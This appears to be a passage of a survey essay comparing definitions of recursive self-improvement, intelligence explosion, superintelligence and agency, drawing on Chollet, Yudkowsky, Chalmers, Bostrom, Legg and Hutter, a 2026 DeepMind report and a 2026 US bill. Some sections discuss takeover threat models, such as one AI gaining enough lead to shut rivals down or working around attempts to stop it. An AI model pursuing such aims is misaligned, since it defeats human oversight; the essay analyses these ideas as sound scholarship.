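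Chollet argues that intelligence is always specific to a situation. Octopuses and humans are each good at their own way of life, and a newborn human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. People also depend on their upbringing, culture and tools. Trying to make an agent much more intelligent by improving only its brain would therefore be like speeding up a factory by running the conveyor belt faster. Chollet also argues that there is no such thing as general intelligence, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method does better than chance when averaged over every possible problem.

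Yudkowsky replies with an example about predicting coin flips. One predictor always gives heads a 73% chance, which is ideal for a coin with that bias and poor for most others. Another uses Laplace's rule of succession, which gives heads a chance of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. It starts at 50%, and after four heads and no tails it gives heads a chance of 5/6. Within a few hundred flips of the 73% coin, it does almost as well as the first predictor, and it can learn any other bias too. A person can learn still more, for instance by noticing that the coin has been alternating between heads and tails.

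The theorem describes a world where every sequence of flips is equally likely, so none of these predictors can expect to do better than a constant guess of 50%. But our world has patterns, so some methods work in more places than others. Humans, for example, have walked on the Moon, unlike octopuses. Yudkowsky doesn't mind if Chollet calls this difference something other than intelligence, just as he didn't mind what anyone called the thing that builds a Dyson sphere.

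Yudkowsky accepts that any mind needs some experience of its surroundings, but argues that it doesn't necessarily need a lot. For example, an AI might need three days to learn to control an octopus's body. He also asks why Chollet's argument wouldn't rule out humans being much more capable than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees depend on their bodies and environment too, yet humans became far more capable.

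Chollet's factory comparison is harder to dismiss. A faster conveyor belt may be held up by the other machines, and a faster AI researcher may be held up by experiments. Yudkowsky allows for such delays when he suggests that AI progress might speed up only fiftyfold if researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster. Chollet can fairly ask how Yudkowsky knows that the figure is 50 and not 2, which is a question about returns that a definition of intelligence can't settle.

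Chollet also uses "self-improving" very broadly. His examples include factory robots that help make better robots, empires that use their armies to win more soldiers, investors who reinvest their earnings, and civilization as a whole, which uses its tools to make better tools. Chollet says that none of this has led to an explosion, and he expects AI to join the process without changing it much. Yudkowsky agrees that these things are self-improving if the word covers any positive feedback loop. But he argues that a nuclear bomb would then be self-improving too, because its neutrons release more neutrons, and we couldn't judge how fast it explodes from how fast investments grow.

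Bringsjord's definition is too narrow to include the machine people are worried about. Chollet's includes that machine, but also so many slow processes that their average speed is a poor guide to how fast the machine would be. The broad use is still common. *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), by METR, an organization that assesses the risks of advanced AI, notes that some people apply the term to any feedback from AI's abilities to its improvement, while others reserve it for strong feedback.

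As evidence that civilization improves slowly, Chollet cited the steady rate of scientific progress. He thought physics had advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, and that mathematics was moving no faster than in 1920. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent science and blamed human bureaucracies, but pointed out that the world economy has grown exponentially. In *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017) sided with Chollet on some points and disliked talk of machine "intelligence" altogether. But he thought science was accelerating, because scientists use its results to do more science, as when quantum physics helps them build new computers. Chollet wrote before AI began to solve major open problems in mathematics, and his claim about that field is much harder to defend now.

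### Definitions that make an explosion easier to prove

Believers in an explosion have also drawn conclusions from their definitions. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, so by definition it designs better machines than they do. Chalmers (2010) states the key idea as a claim about intelligence, that a machine more intelligent than humans will be better than humans at designing machines. This could be false in the ordinary sense of "intelligent". Chalmers recognizes that the abilities we want to increase may not go together with the ability to design better software, a possibility Yampolskiy lists as the "correlation obstacle".

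Chalmers also used a definition to answer the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who objected that the gains might shrink so fast that their total approaches a limit, as happens when each gain is half the one before. Chalmers replied that he had defined each generation as exceeding the last by at least some fixed amount δ. After n generations the total gain is at least nδ, which eventually passes any limit. He granted that McDermott could still question the premise that each generation will be able to produce the next. If the gains shrink as McDermott suggests, some generation will be unable to produce one better by δ, and the sequence will stop.

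Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, requires a recursively self-improving system to get better at getting better, and adds that a true one is thought to be free of diminishing returns. He contrasts it with a program that makes other programs faster and then works on its own code. That program might gain 20% the first time, 3% the second, and nothing after a few more rounds. If "recursive self-improvement" can only mean a process without diminishing returns, then it is bound to lead to enormous gains. But we would not know whether a real machine was recursively self-improving until we had seen its gains continue.

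Yampolskiy's definition also excludes some cases that Yudkowsky included. A system that buys more memory does not qualify, though one that invents a faster kind of memory might. When human scientists and AI programs design better AI together, Yampolskiy calls the result "indirect" at most, because the scientists have not improved. These distinctions might be useful to a software engineer, but a government that wants to know how much warning it will have of an intelligence explosion needs to include hardware purchases and teams of humans and AI.

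One could also define "explosion" too strictly, by requiring growth that would become infinite at some definite date. If an AI takes a year to double its abilities, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth of this kind is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. It requires the time for one trip around the feedback loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. But he also points out that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. Suppose the doublings take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would then take infinitely long, but 10 are complete within three years and 30 within four, by which time the AI's abilities have grown about a billionfold. A definition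 that required infinite growth would exclude this case, even though the difference would matter very little to anyone living through it.

### The excluded-case test

Yudkowsky's complaint about Mahoney and Bringsjord can serve as a test for any proof about self-improvement. We can check whether the proof's definition excludes a case that both sides meant to ask about. Yudkowsky's case is a program that works on its code for a week and then builds nanotechnology. Bringsjord's definition excludes it because the program is still a Turing machine at the end of the week, so his proof does not bear on whether such a program could exist.

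Mahoney's definition may pass the test, depending on the details. If the program worked without outside information and kept producing better successors, he could count it as self-improving. But the bound would not prevent the program from doing any of this, so counting it as self-improving does not help a sceptic. The test is only a first check, and we still have to ask whether the theorem rules out anything the program would need to do.

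The test also depends on the two sides agreeing about which cases they meant, and they may disagree about some, such as Hanson's economy of copied brains. People should therefore choose their test cases before they see a proof. Otherwise, each side will be tempted to choose cases that the other side's definition gets wrong.

Passing the test does not show that a case is possible. For centuries inventors drew wheels that were supposed to turn forever and grind corn without any source of power. A good definition of "perpetual motion machine" has to include those wheels, even though none of them could work. Similarly, we can understand Yudkowsky's story about the program even if no program could ever do what it describes.

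The laws of thermodynamics rule out perpetual motion wheels whatever we call them, and a sceptic about an intelligence explosion would need an argument like that. Yampolskiy lists some limits that might supply one. The speed of light and other physical constants limit how fast any computer can run. Some tasks leave no room for improvement, such as checkers, for which computers have already worked out perfect play. Such limits apply to every machine, however we define self-improvement, but to prevent an explosion they would have to take effect not far above human ability. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a supernova, which is not infinitely hot but is still too hot to survive in a fireproof suit. Yampolskiy himself says we are "obviously far away" from running out of matter to build computers with.

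## What different definitions of superintelligence would count

Whether physical limits rule out superintelligence depends partly on how far above human ability a system must be to count, and researchers set that threshold at very different levels.

The best-known definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), is any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually all domains of interest. Unlike Good's ultraintelligent machine, it could be worse than people at a few things. Bostrom leaves open how anyone would build it and whether it would be conscious. He says a chess program does not qualify because it is clever at only one thing. He describes three possible forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds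 and far outperforms any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a person and much better.

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The mouse gives readers a rough idea of the distance, which a bare number would not, but the threshold depends on whether "as far beyond" refers to a difference or a ratio. If a mouse scored 1 on some scale of intelligence and the most intelligent human scored 100, AI++ would start at 199 using the difference and at 10,000 using the ratio.

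### Legg and Hutter's formula

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a scale of this kind in 2007. They define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E.

- π, the agent, is a rule for choosing the next action, given everything the agent has seen and done so far.
- μ, an environment, is a game or task that answers each action with an observation and a reward.
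- E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

The score is therefore a weighted sum of how well the agent does in every computable environment. Each extra bit in an environment's program halves its weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. An agent would have to master 1,024 of the 20-bit environments to gain as much as from mastering one 10-bit environment.

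Nobody can calculate this score exactly, since it covers infinitely many environments and no program can compute K in general. The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that, for any computable agent, some contrived choice of language gives it nearly the highest possible score. The formula ranks agents but sets no cutoff, so someone has to decide how high a superintelligence must score.

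### Google DeepMind's account

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report to which Legg and Hutter both contributed, uses their formula mainly as a guide. It describes intelligence as a continuum and so treats precise boundaries as unnecessary. It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system about as good as the median human at most cognitive tasks. ASI, or artificial superintelligence, has to outperform large groups of human experts at virtually everything people do. AIXI is at the top of the continuum. It is a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on the formula, and no computer could run it.

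To show roughly where ASI begins, Genewein and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better than this group, and might take a tenth of the time. They limit the technology to 2010 because better tools let people do more. With no limit, the experts could match an ASI at any task by building one and giving it the task.

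They also consider calling a system an ASI only if a large group of humans could add almost nothing to its performance. That would set the bar higher, perhaps much higher, because people using AI might still contribute something long after AI could outperform people working without it. They concede that a system that only matched human experts, but did so across a broad range of tasks, would arguably be a kind of superintelligence too, since no human is an expert in law, chemistry and Hungarian poetry at once.

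### Five cases

The definitions are easier to compare on particular cases. Since Legg and Hutter have no cutoff, their column gives a guess at the score.

| Case | Bostrom | Chalmers (AI++) | Legg and Hutter | Genewein and colleagues (ASI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A superhuman game player | No | No | Low | No |
| A 2026 model that proves famous theorems but gets easy questions about pictures wrong | No | No | Unknown, but far above the game player | No |
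| A large company | No | No | Perhaps above any one employee | No |
| A human mind run 1,000 times faster | Yes | No | Same as at normal speed | Probably not |
| A machine that builds a Dyson sphere | Almost certainly | Probably | Probably very high | Almost certainly |

A game-playing program is the easiest case to classify. Genewein and colleagues explicitly exclude DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, along with AlphaFold, from their definition of superintelligence because each is superhuman in only one domain.

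The 2026 model is much less narrow. The recent AI achievements they list include a proof about when the equations for a flowing fluid break down, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. Yet such models still misread pictures in ways that hardly any person would. All the definitions with a cutoff exclude the model for now, but they differ on what it would have to improve. Bostrom's "virtually all" allows some gaps, and he doesn't specify whether seeing is a small gap or a large one. Under Legg and Hutter's formula, poor vision might lower the model's score only slightly, because an environment full of realistic images may take a very long program to specify and would then have almost no weight. Under Genewein and colleagues' definition, even perfect vision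 would not be enough, because the model would have to outperform a whole field of experts in nearly every field. It may already do so in mathematics, where it has solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

No definition in the table counts a company as a superintelligence, but the reasons differ. In a 1998 paper with a similar definition, Bostrom excluded companies because they are not intellects and do some things worse than a single person, such as holding a conversation in real time. Chalmers's levels apply only to artificial intelligence. For Genewein and colleagues, a large company is roughly what an ASI has to outperform. Legg and Hutter's formula applies to anything that acts, and it doesn't penalize a company for being slow, because the environment waits for each action.

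For the same reason, running a human mind a thousand times faster does not raise its score on their formula. The definitions differ most on this case. Bostrom counts it as a speed superintelligence. Chalmers stipulates that extra speed alone is not extra intelligence, partly to discuss an explosion in speed separately from an explosion in intelligence. Under Genewein and colleagues' definition, the answer depends partly on total thinking time. An ASI should outperform a group of at least ten thousand experts working for a decade, and do so in about a tenth of the time. Ten thousand experts do a hundred thousand years of thinking in a decade, while the fast mind does a thousand years of thinking in one year. A single fast mind would therefore have at most 1% of the group's thinking time, though a few hundred copies of it could make up the difference.

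A government that wanted to keep up with such a mind would find little reassurance in Chalmers's verdict, because it would still face an opponent that could spend nearly three years thinking about each day's news.

Building a Dyson sphere would not by itself show that a machine is superhuman in virtually all domains, as Bostrom's definition requires. Yudkowsky chose the example because it ought to be the clearest case, but we can imagine a swarm of simple self-copying machines that enclose a star by instinct, as corals build a reef, and can do nothing else. The swarm would fail Bostrom's definition, although it would still matter enormously to anyone nearby. A superintelligence also doesn't have to be able to build such a sphere, and Genewein and colleagues warn that even an AI far beyond human level might not be able to.

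### Whether intelligence is one quantity

All these definitions assume that a machine can be more or less intelligent, and many claims about an explosion also assume that we can say by how much. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, quotes two researchers whose minimum target is a machine two to three orders of magnitude above human level, or a hundred to a thousand times as intelligent. IQ scores cannot give this a meaning because they only rank people against each other, and someone with an IQ of 200 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 100. Thorstad grants the idea of general intelligence for the sake of argument, but he asks for an explanation of claims that the intelligence of AI has grown 33-million-fold in fifty years.

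"The Betterness Explosion", a June 2011 blog post by Robin Hanson, parodies the assumption by imagining someone who discovers a theory of betterness. He uses it to become healthier, richer and better organised, and to improve the theory itself. After a few rounds he can build a better business or army, and soon he rules the world. Nobody worries about this, because "better" only sums up many different things we like, and we have no reason to expect one theory to improve them all. Hanson thinks "intelligence" likewise sums up how well something does at many mental tasks. If so, it will grow through many separate improvements, and nobody should expect one machine to find a trick that improves performance on all those tasks at once.

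AI progress since 2011 gives some support to both sides. The same general-purpose models have become much better at mathematics, programming and law, which suggests that these skills have more in common than the ingredients of betterness do. But Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold each year for a decade, which they attribute largely to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. Hanson expected something close to this, though the total gain has been enormous.

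The writer Magnus Vinding makes a related objection by separating two senses of "intelligence". The first is an individual's cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning. The second is the ability to achieve goals in general, which also depends on tools, accumulated knowledge and other people. A surgeon stranded on a desert island keeps her intelligence in the first sense but loses most of it in the second. Human brains have changed little in the last 50,000 years, while humanity's ability to achieve goals has grown enormously.

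This is a problem for the argument that a machine more intelligent than any person could design a better machine than people can. Thousands of people work together to design a modern AI system, using chips that thousands of others design and make. A machine could have better cognitive abilities than any one of them and still be worse at the job than all of them together.

Genewein and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing an ASI with large groups of experts. A machine that outperforms such groups at virtually everything presumably outperforms them at designing AI. But this makes the first step of the argument harder, since people would have to build a far more capable machine before the explosion could be expected to start. A much weaker machine might also start one, as Yudkowsky thinks, but then someone has to show that it is good enough at AI research.

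### Chalmers's argument without "intelligence"

Chalmers recognises that his argument assumes a single measure of intelligence, and he offers another version that doesn't. It uses two capacities, which he calls G and H, and rests on three assumptions.

1. G amplifies itself. A system with more G is better, by at least the same proportion, at creating systems with G.
2. People can create a system with more G than they have.
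3. H is a capacity that we care about, and a large enough increase in G always produces some increase in H.

By the second assumption, people create a system with more G than they have. By the first, that system can create another with more G than itself, and so on. G therefore explodes unless something interferes, such as a war or a decision to stop. By the third assumption, H explodes too.

In the original argument, intelligence is both G and H. In the new version, G might be programming ability and H might be some kind of reasoning that scientists use. Even if Hanson accepted that these are separate skills, he would still have to explain why improving one would not improve the other. The argument only needs them to go together in one type of system that people know how to build. Still, it is easier to believe that better programmers will create better scientists than that they will create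 happier beings.

Massimo Pigliucci, another philosopher, heard Chalmers speak in New York. In an exasperated review published by IEET, an institute for technology ethics, he complained that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++. When people in the audience asked about intelligence, Chalmers replied that the argument needed only a quantity G. He linked G to a set of cognitive capacities without saying which ones or how, and added that "more work would have to be done". Pigliucci also suspected that the argument changed subject partway through. If the case for an explosion began with the growth of computing power, he asked, shouldn't its conclusion be about computing power too?

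In the published paper, Chalmers answers some of Pigliucci's criticisms. He defines the three levels, suggests programming ability as a candidate for G, and says that hardware trends are a poor guide to when AI will arrive. But Pigliucci was right to want G specified, because its growth may depend on how we measure it, as a chess program's returns do.

Suppose the first version of an AI programmer fails at half the tasks people give it, and each version creates a successor that fails half as often. The success rate rises from 50% to 75% to 87.5%, by smaller and smaller amounts as it approaches 100%. But the number of tasks attempted per failure grows explosively, doubling with each version from 2 to 4 to 8 and so on without limit.

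Neither measure is wrong, so we have to look at H, the capacity we care about. For someone who asks the AI one question at a time, an improvement in accuracy from 99.9% to 99.99% hardly matters. For a job with a thousand steps that must all succeed, the same improvement raises the chance of finishing from about 37% to about 90%. Chalmers's third assumption is the one to check, because anyone can find a scale on which a series of improving machines grows without limit, but the scale matters only if something we care about grows with it.

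Specifying G and H also would not show that G amplifies itself. Thorstad doubts any claim of long-lasting rapid growth, because research usually gets harder as people find the easy ideas. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but the progress that a given amount of research produced fell by a factor of 18. If the ability to program AI systems behaves like this, then however "intelligence" is defined, a system with twice the ability may not be able to build a successor that doubles it again.

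### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Philosophers can leave borderline cases open, but a court has to decide the one in front of it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but somebody has to decide whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars, because anyone who breaks it may be fined.

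In September 2026 two members of the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, introduced a bill under which people who build a superintelligence could go to prison for up to 20 years. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary of their plan, counts an AI system as superintelligent if its abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

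The second definition resembles the Dyson sphere remark, since it defines a machine by what it could do to the world. The first is far broader than anything in the table. It requires only a broad range of domains, while Bostrom requires virtually all; it doesn't specify which humans to compare the system with; and it includes systems that only match them. A human mind copied onto a computer and run at ordinary speed would match human performance, so it would be a superintelligence under the first definition if the copy counts as an AI system.

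Because the bill's definition includes the word "match", it could cover a system that only equals people across a broad range of tasks. That is roughly what Genewein and colleagues call AGI, which is one level below ASI and two below AIXI. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), a report for the Associated Press, describes the ban as covering only a system that exceeds human cognitive ability. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI released its model Astra on the same day in September that Sanders announced the plan, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he was right, the bill's sponsors could call Astra a superintelligence, though it would not meet any of the definitions in the table.

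The bill also bans systems that are not yet superintelligent. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in a libertarian magazine, objects mainly to this part. The bill lists six "precursor" characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence, and bans anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. The sponsors said when they announced the bill that today's models can already do both. Reason concludes that, by the sponsors' own description, the bill would outlaw the AI that leading companies are developing now.

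People could argue about the word "greatly". In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as models had in an earlier period, and attributed most of the speedup to the use of AI in research. It is unclear whether a doubling is enough, but as Reason points out, the bill covers a system that automates the research however much it speeds that research up. The article also criticizes the bill for mentioning recursive self-improvement once without defining it. The missing definition matters because Casar has since called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement alone, and when an interviewer asked how that would work, he referred to this bill.

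Sanders and Casar may not object to covering existing systems, since they presented the abilities of today's models as a reason to act. According to their summary, the bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has set rules, and the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as hacking. That policy is coherent, but it would ban much of current AI development, and voters who hear only the bill's title might expect it to apply to machines that don't exist yet.

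Supporters have also answered the complaint that the definition is contested. Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a petition to Congress, credits Yampolskiy with the reply that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent it may be too late. The second point is a good reason to set the boundary below the point where a system is clearly superintelligent, but it doesn't show how far below. The threat of prison makes a vague boundary a more serious problem, particularly since Reason notes that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

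American drug law lists hundreds of controlled substances, and since 1986 it has also covered drugs that are "substantially similar" to certain substances on the list, if they are meant for human consumption. A department of AI could likewise publish a list of banned systems and extend the ban to anything substantially similar. But while a chemist can compare a molecule's structure with the listed ones before making it, an AI company often learns what a model can do only by training and testing it, and by then it might already have broken the law under this bill.

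## What counts as an agent

In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky often writes "an agency" where others would write "an agent". He explains in a footnote that he wants to include well-coordinated groups of agents rather than assume a single intelligence. His examples of rational agencies are individuals, firms, machine intelligences and well-coordinated populations of machine intelligences. These agencies don't have to act for anyone else, whereas *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that agency in law is a relationship in which one person agrees to act for another and under the other's control.

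The answer to his question about growth can depend on whether we look at one AI or a group. Suppose a thousand AIs share every discovery, and each discovery of size 1 helps each of them make new discoveries of size 0.0011. One of these AIs working alone has a k of 0.0011, and its progress stops almost at once. As long as they don't all discover the same things, the group has a k of 1.1, and its progress grows without limit.

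Yudkowsky describes two extremes. In a local explosion, one project finds an improvement that pushes its AI's k above 1, and rival AIs work too differently to copy it. A lead of seven days can then grow until the leader can shut its rivals down. In a global explosion, the AIs are similar enough to trade improvements, so the whole economy of AIs takes off although none of them could have done so alone. Our ancestors pulled away from chimpanzees because their genetic improvements never reached the chimpanzees, but knowledge can spread between countries. Yudkowsky makes this point with China's economy, which was growing by about 8% a year while Australia's grew by 3%, a difference he attributes to China importing knowledge that already existed. He leans towards the local extreme, mainly because he expects the returns on intelligence to be very large.

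Even the broader word "agency" does not cover the global extreme. Yudkowsky imagines that large AIs there might split into parts with their own goals because information could not move around inside them fast enough. There would be plenty of trade but no overall coordination, so an economy could explode without being an agency. After the explosion, a single agency could steer the future by its own preferences and work around attempts to stop it. Yudkowsky suggests that in an economy of a million cooperating AIs, one AI with human-friendly goals might secure a millionth of the universe for things people value, which he notes is still a lot of matter and energy.

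### Six cases and four accounts

Researchers have never agreed on what an agent is. Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings wrote in 1995 that the term "defies attempts to produce a single universally accepted definition". *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) quotes them and describes the two senses they distinguished. In the weak sense, an agent works on its own, interacts with other agents, responds to its surroundings and takes initiative. The strong sense adds human-like properties such as belief, intention and obligation.

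Even formal work on agents may begin with examples. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) takes living organisms as its primary examples. It treats humans as undeniable agents and includes bacteria, though its arguments would still work if only humans were agents. To compare definitions, we need some harder cases alongside a person and a bacterium. We can use a thermostat, a company, a chess program, and a language model with tools, meaning one that can run commands and operate other software.

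To decide whether something is an agent, the philosopher Daniel Dennett would ask whether we can predict its behaviour by treating it as rational. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) calls this the intentional stance. We work out what the thing ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. Suppose we overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone, telling her husband to buy wine because he is bringing his boss home to dinner within the hour. We can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. To make the same prediction, a Martian who knew only physics would have to calculate every turn and near-collision on the way.

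Dennett extends the intentional stance to clams, chess computers and even thermostats, though he thinks a thermostat is about the weakest case worth considering. He excludes the lectern in his lecture room. Saying that it wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world would correctly predict that it stays put, but we already knew that it would. An engineer might reply that she can predict a thermostat without the intentional stance too, and a Martian able to predict our every movement could say the same about us. Dennett answers that we can choose whether to adopt the stance, but that its success is "perfectly objective". A Martian who predicted every movement of a stockbroker's fingers would still miss that she could have placed the same order in countless other ways, with the same effect on the market.

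In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett adds a further requirement, the unity condition. An animal seeks food in many different ways, and no single chemical explanation covers all of them and nothing else. Saying that the animal wants food therefore identifies a pattern that chemical explanations would not capture. A simple thermostat seems to fail this condition, because one mechanism explains everything it does.

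Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, object to letting an observer's convenience decide what counts as an agent. They require an agent to distinguish itself from its surroundings, to be an active source of its actions, and to act according to norms of its own. A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions. It builds and repairs its own membrane, it drives its own movement, and it will die if it doesn't find food, which gives it a norm to act by.

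They test these conditions on cases that narrowly fail:

- A person with Parkinson's disease produces her own tremors, but the tremors do not follow any norm of hers.
- A kitten needs to stay warm, but when its mother warms it, the mother is the one acting.
- A cell may benefit from the water that passes through its membrane by osmosis, but it does nothing to move the water.

Each case meets two of the three conditions and fails the other, so it shows what that condition is for. Many people would agree, before hearing the conditions, that none of these cases is an action.

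Barandiaran and colleagues say that a system that only optimises a function fixed from outside should not count as a model of agency. This excludes thermostats and chess programs, because people choose their goals, and probably language models too, because developers train them to do well on measures the developers chose. Barandiaran and colleagues do not require an agent to be alive, and they leave the agency of groups for later work. *A Matter of Time* (2026) takes a similar biological approach but treats agency as dependent on the scale at which we look. It also requires anticipation, which separates agency from mere self-maintenance.

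These restrictions make sense for studying how action began in living things. They would be less useful for forecasting what a machine will do, because a machine that pursues a goal with great skill is just as powerful if someone else chose the goal.

### Weighing "agent" against "device"

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. Their observer compares two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. A device follows rules that link what it senses to what it does, while an agent pursues a goal, perhaps with some mistakes. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

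P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

where A is the average probability of the behaviour over all the goals the observer considers, and D is its average probability over all the device rules.

One test compared the device and agent explanations for the movements of a triangle on a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device explanation by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured the agent explanation by more than 900 to one. They also favoured the agent explanation, by nearly 100,000 to one, when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36. That balloon was hard to get to, and simple rules would have been unlikely to lead the triangle there.

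Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat "on the knife edge" between device and agent, because the rule "if the room is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the chosen temperature". The part of AlphaGo that suggests moves is a much clearer case of an agent, even if it never looks ahead. We would have to list an enormous number of apparently arbitrary weights to describe it as a device, but its goal is just to win at Go.

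The result also depends on which kinds of agent the observer considers. In one trial the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. An observer who considered only agents with a fixed goal would favour the device explanation by about a trillion to one. When Orseau and colleagues also allowed for agents that occasionally change their goals, the same moves favoured the agent explanation by hundreds of trillions to one.

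### What the thermostat would have done

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that Orseau and colleagues consider only what a system does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does exactly what it would do if it wanted to stop the water. Kenton and colleagues instead define an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. A firm would probably change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, whereas the rock would not adjust to a wider pipe.

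"Discovering Agents" illustrates its test for agency with a mouse standing on ice between two squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand square otherwise. The mouse ends up in the square it chose 75% of the time and slips into the other one the rest of the time. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. If it chooses left, the probability is 30%. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips three times out of four, choosing left gives it the 70% chance instead. If the mouse learns about the new ice and starts choosing left, that is evidence that it was choosing right to get the cheese.

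A thermostat fails the same sort of test. Suppose someone sets it to 20°C in a room that is at 17°C. It turns on the heater, and the room warms up. If someone then replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches the machine on at 17°C and leaves it running as the room falls to 16°C. To keep the room at 20°C, it would now have to switch the machine off when the room is too cold, and it has no mechanism for making that change.

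If the thermostat's designers had known about the cooler, however, they would have wired the thermostat the other way round. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is an agent only when considered together with the process that created it. They say much the same about most programs that learn by trial and error. Once training has ended, such a program won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects, but training under the new conditions would have produced a different program. They consider this an important insight because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

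A bacterium may be like the thermostat. If its tail began to drive it away from food, it would presumably keep swimming the wrong way, though natural selection might correct the fault in later generations. Language models are harder to classify because developers usually fix a model's weights after training, but when a command does the opposite of what the model predicted, the model can often detect this and change course during the same task. By this test, a language model with tools may have a better claim to be an agent than a bacterium does, though Barandiaran and colleagues would rank the bacterium higher.

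| Case | Dennett | Barandiaran and colleagues | Orseau and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly | Yes |
| A bacterium | Probably | Yes | Depends on its behaviour | Perhaps only with natural selection |
| A thermostat | Barely | No | Borderline | Only with its designers |
| A company | Probably | Left open | Probably | Yes |
| A chess program | Yes | No | Probably | If it can learn that the rules have changed |
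| A language model with tools | Probably | Probably not | Probably | Often |

Several of these answers are inferences, since none of the four accounts discusses every case. The person is the only case that all four clearly count as an agent, so someone who explains "agent" by pointing to three people doesn't show which account she accepts. She would show much more by saying whether a bacterium or a thermostat is an agent.

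### Choosing a frame of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no system is an agent in itself. They start from four conditions adapted from Barandiaran and colleagues: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that applying any of these conditions requires first making a choice.

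- The physicist Niels Bohr considered a person holding a stick. We can treat the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
- Whether a system causes its own actions depends on which causes we include in our model. Kenton and colleagues accept this about their own test.
- We can find a goal for anything. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C could have the goal of setting it to 20°C, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill.
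- A program that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if we look at how its responses vary, and fixed if we look at the rule that produces them.

Abel and colleagues call a set of such choices a reference frame and conclude that we can measure a system's agency only relative to one.

We can still define "agent" by example. People learn the word "speed" from examples without much trouble, even though speed is relative to a frame too. A passenger walking forward through a train may be moving at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground, but has a definite speed once we choose a frame. Similarly, whether the thermostat passes Kenton's test has a definite answer once we say whether the designers are part of the system.

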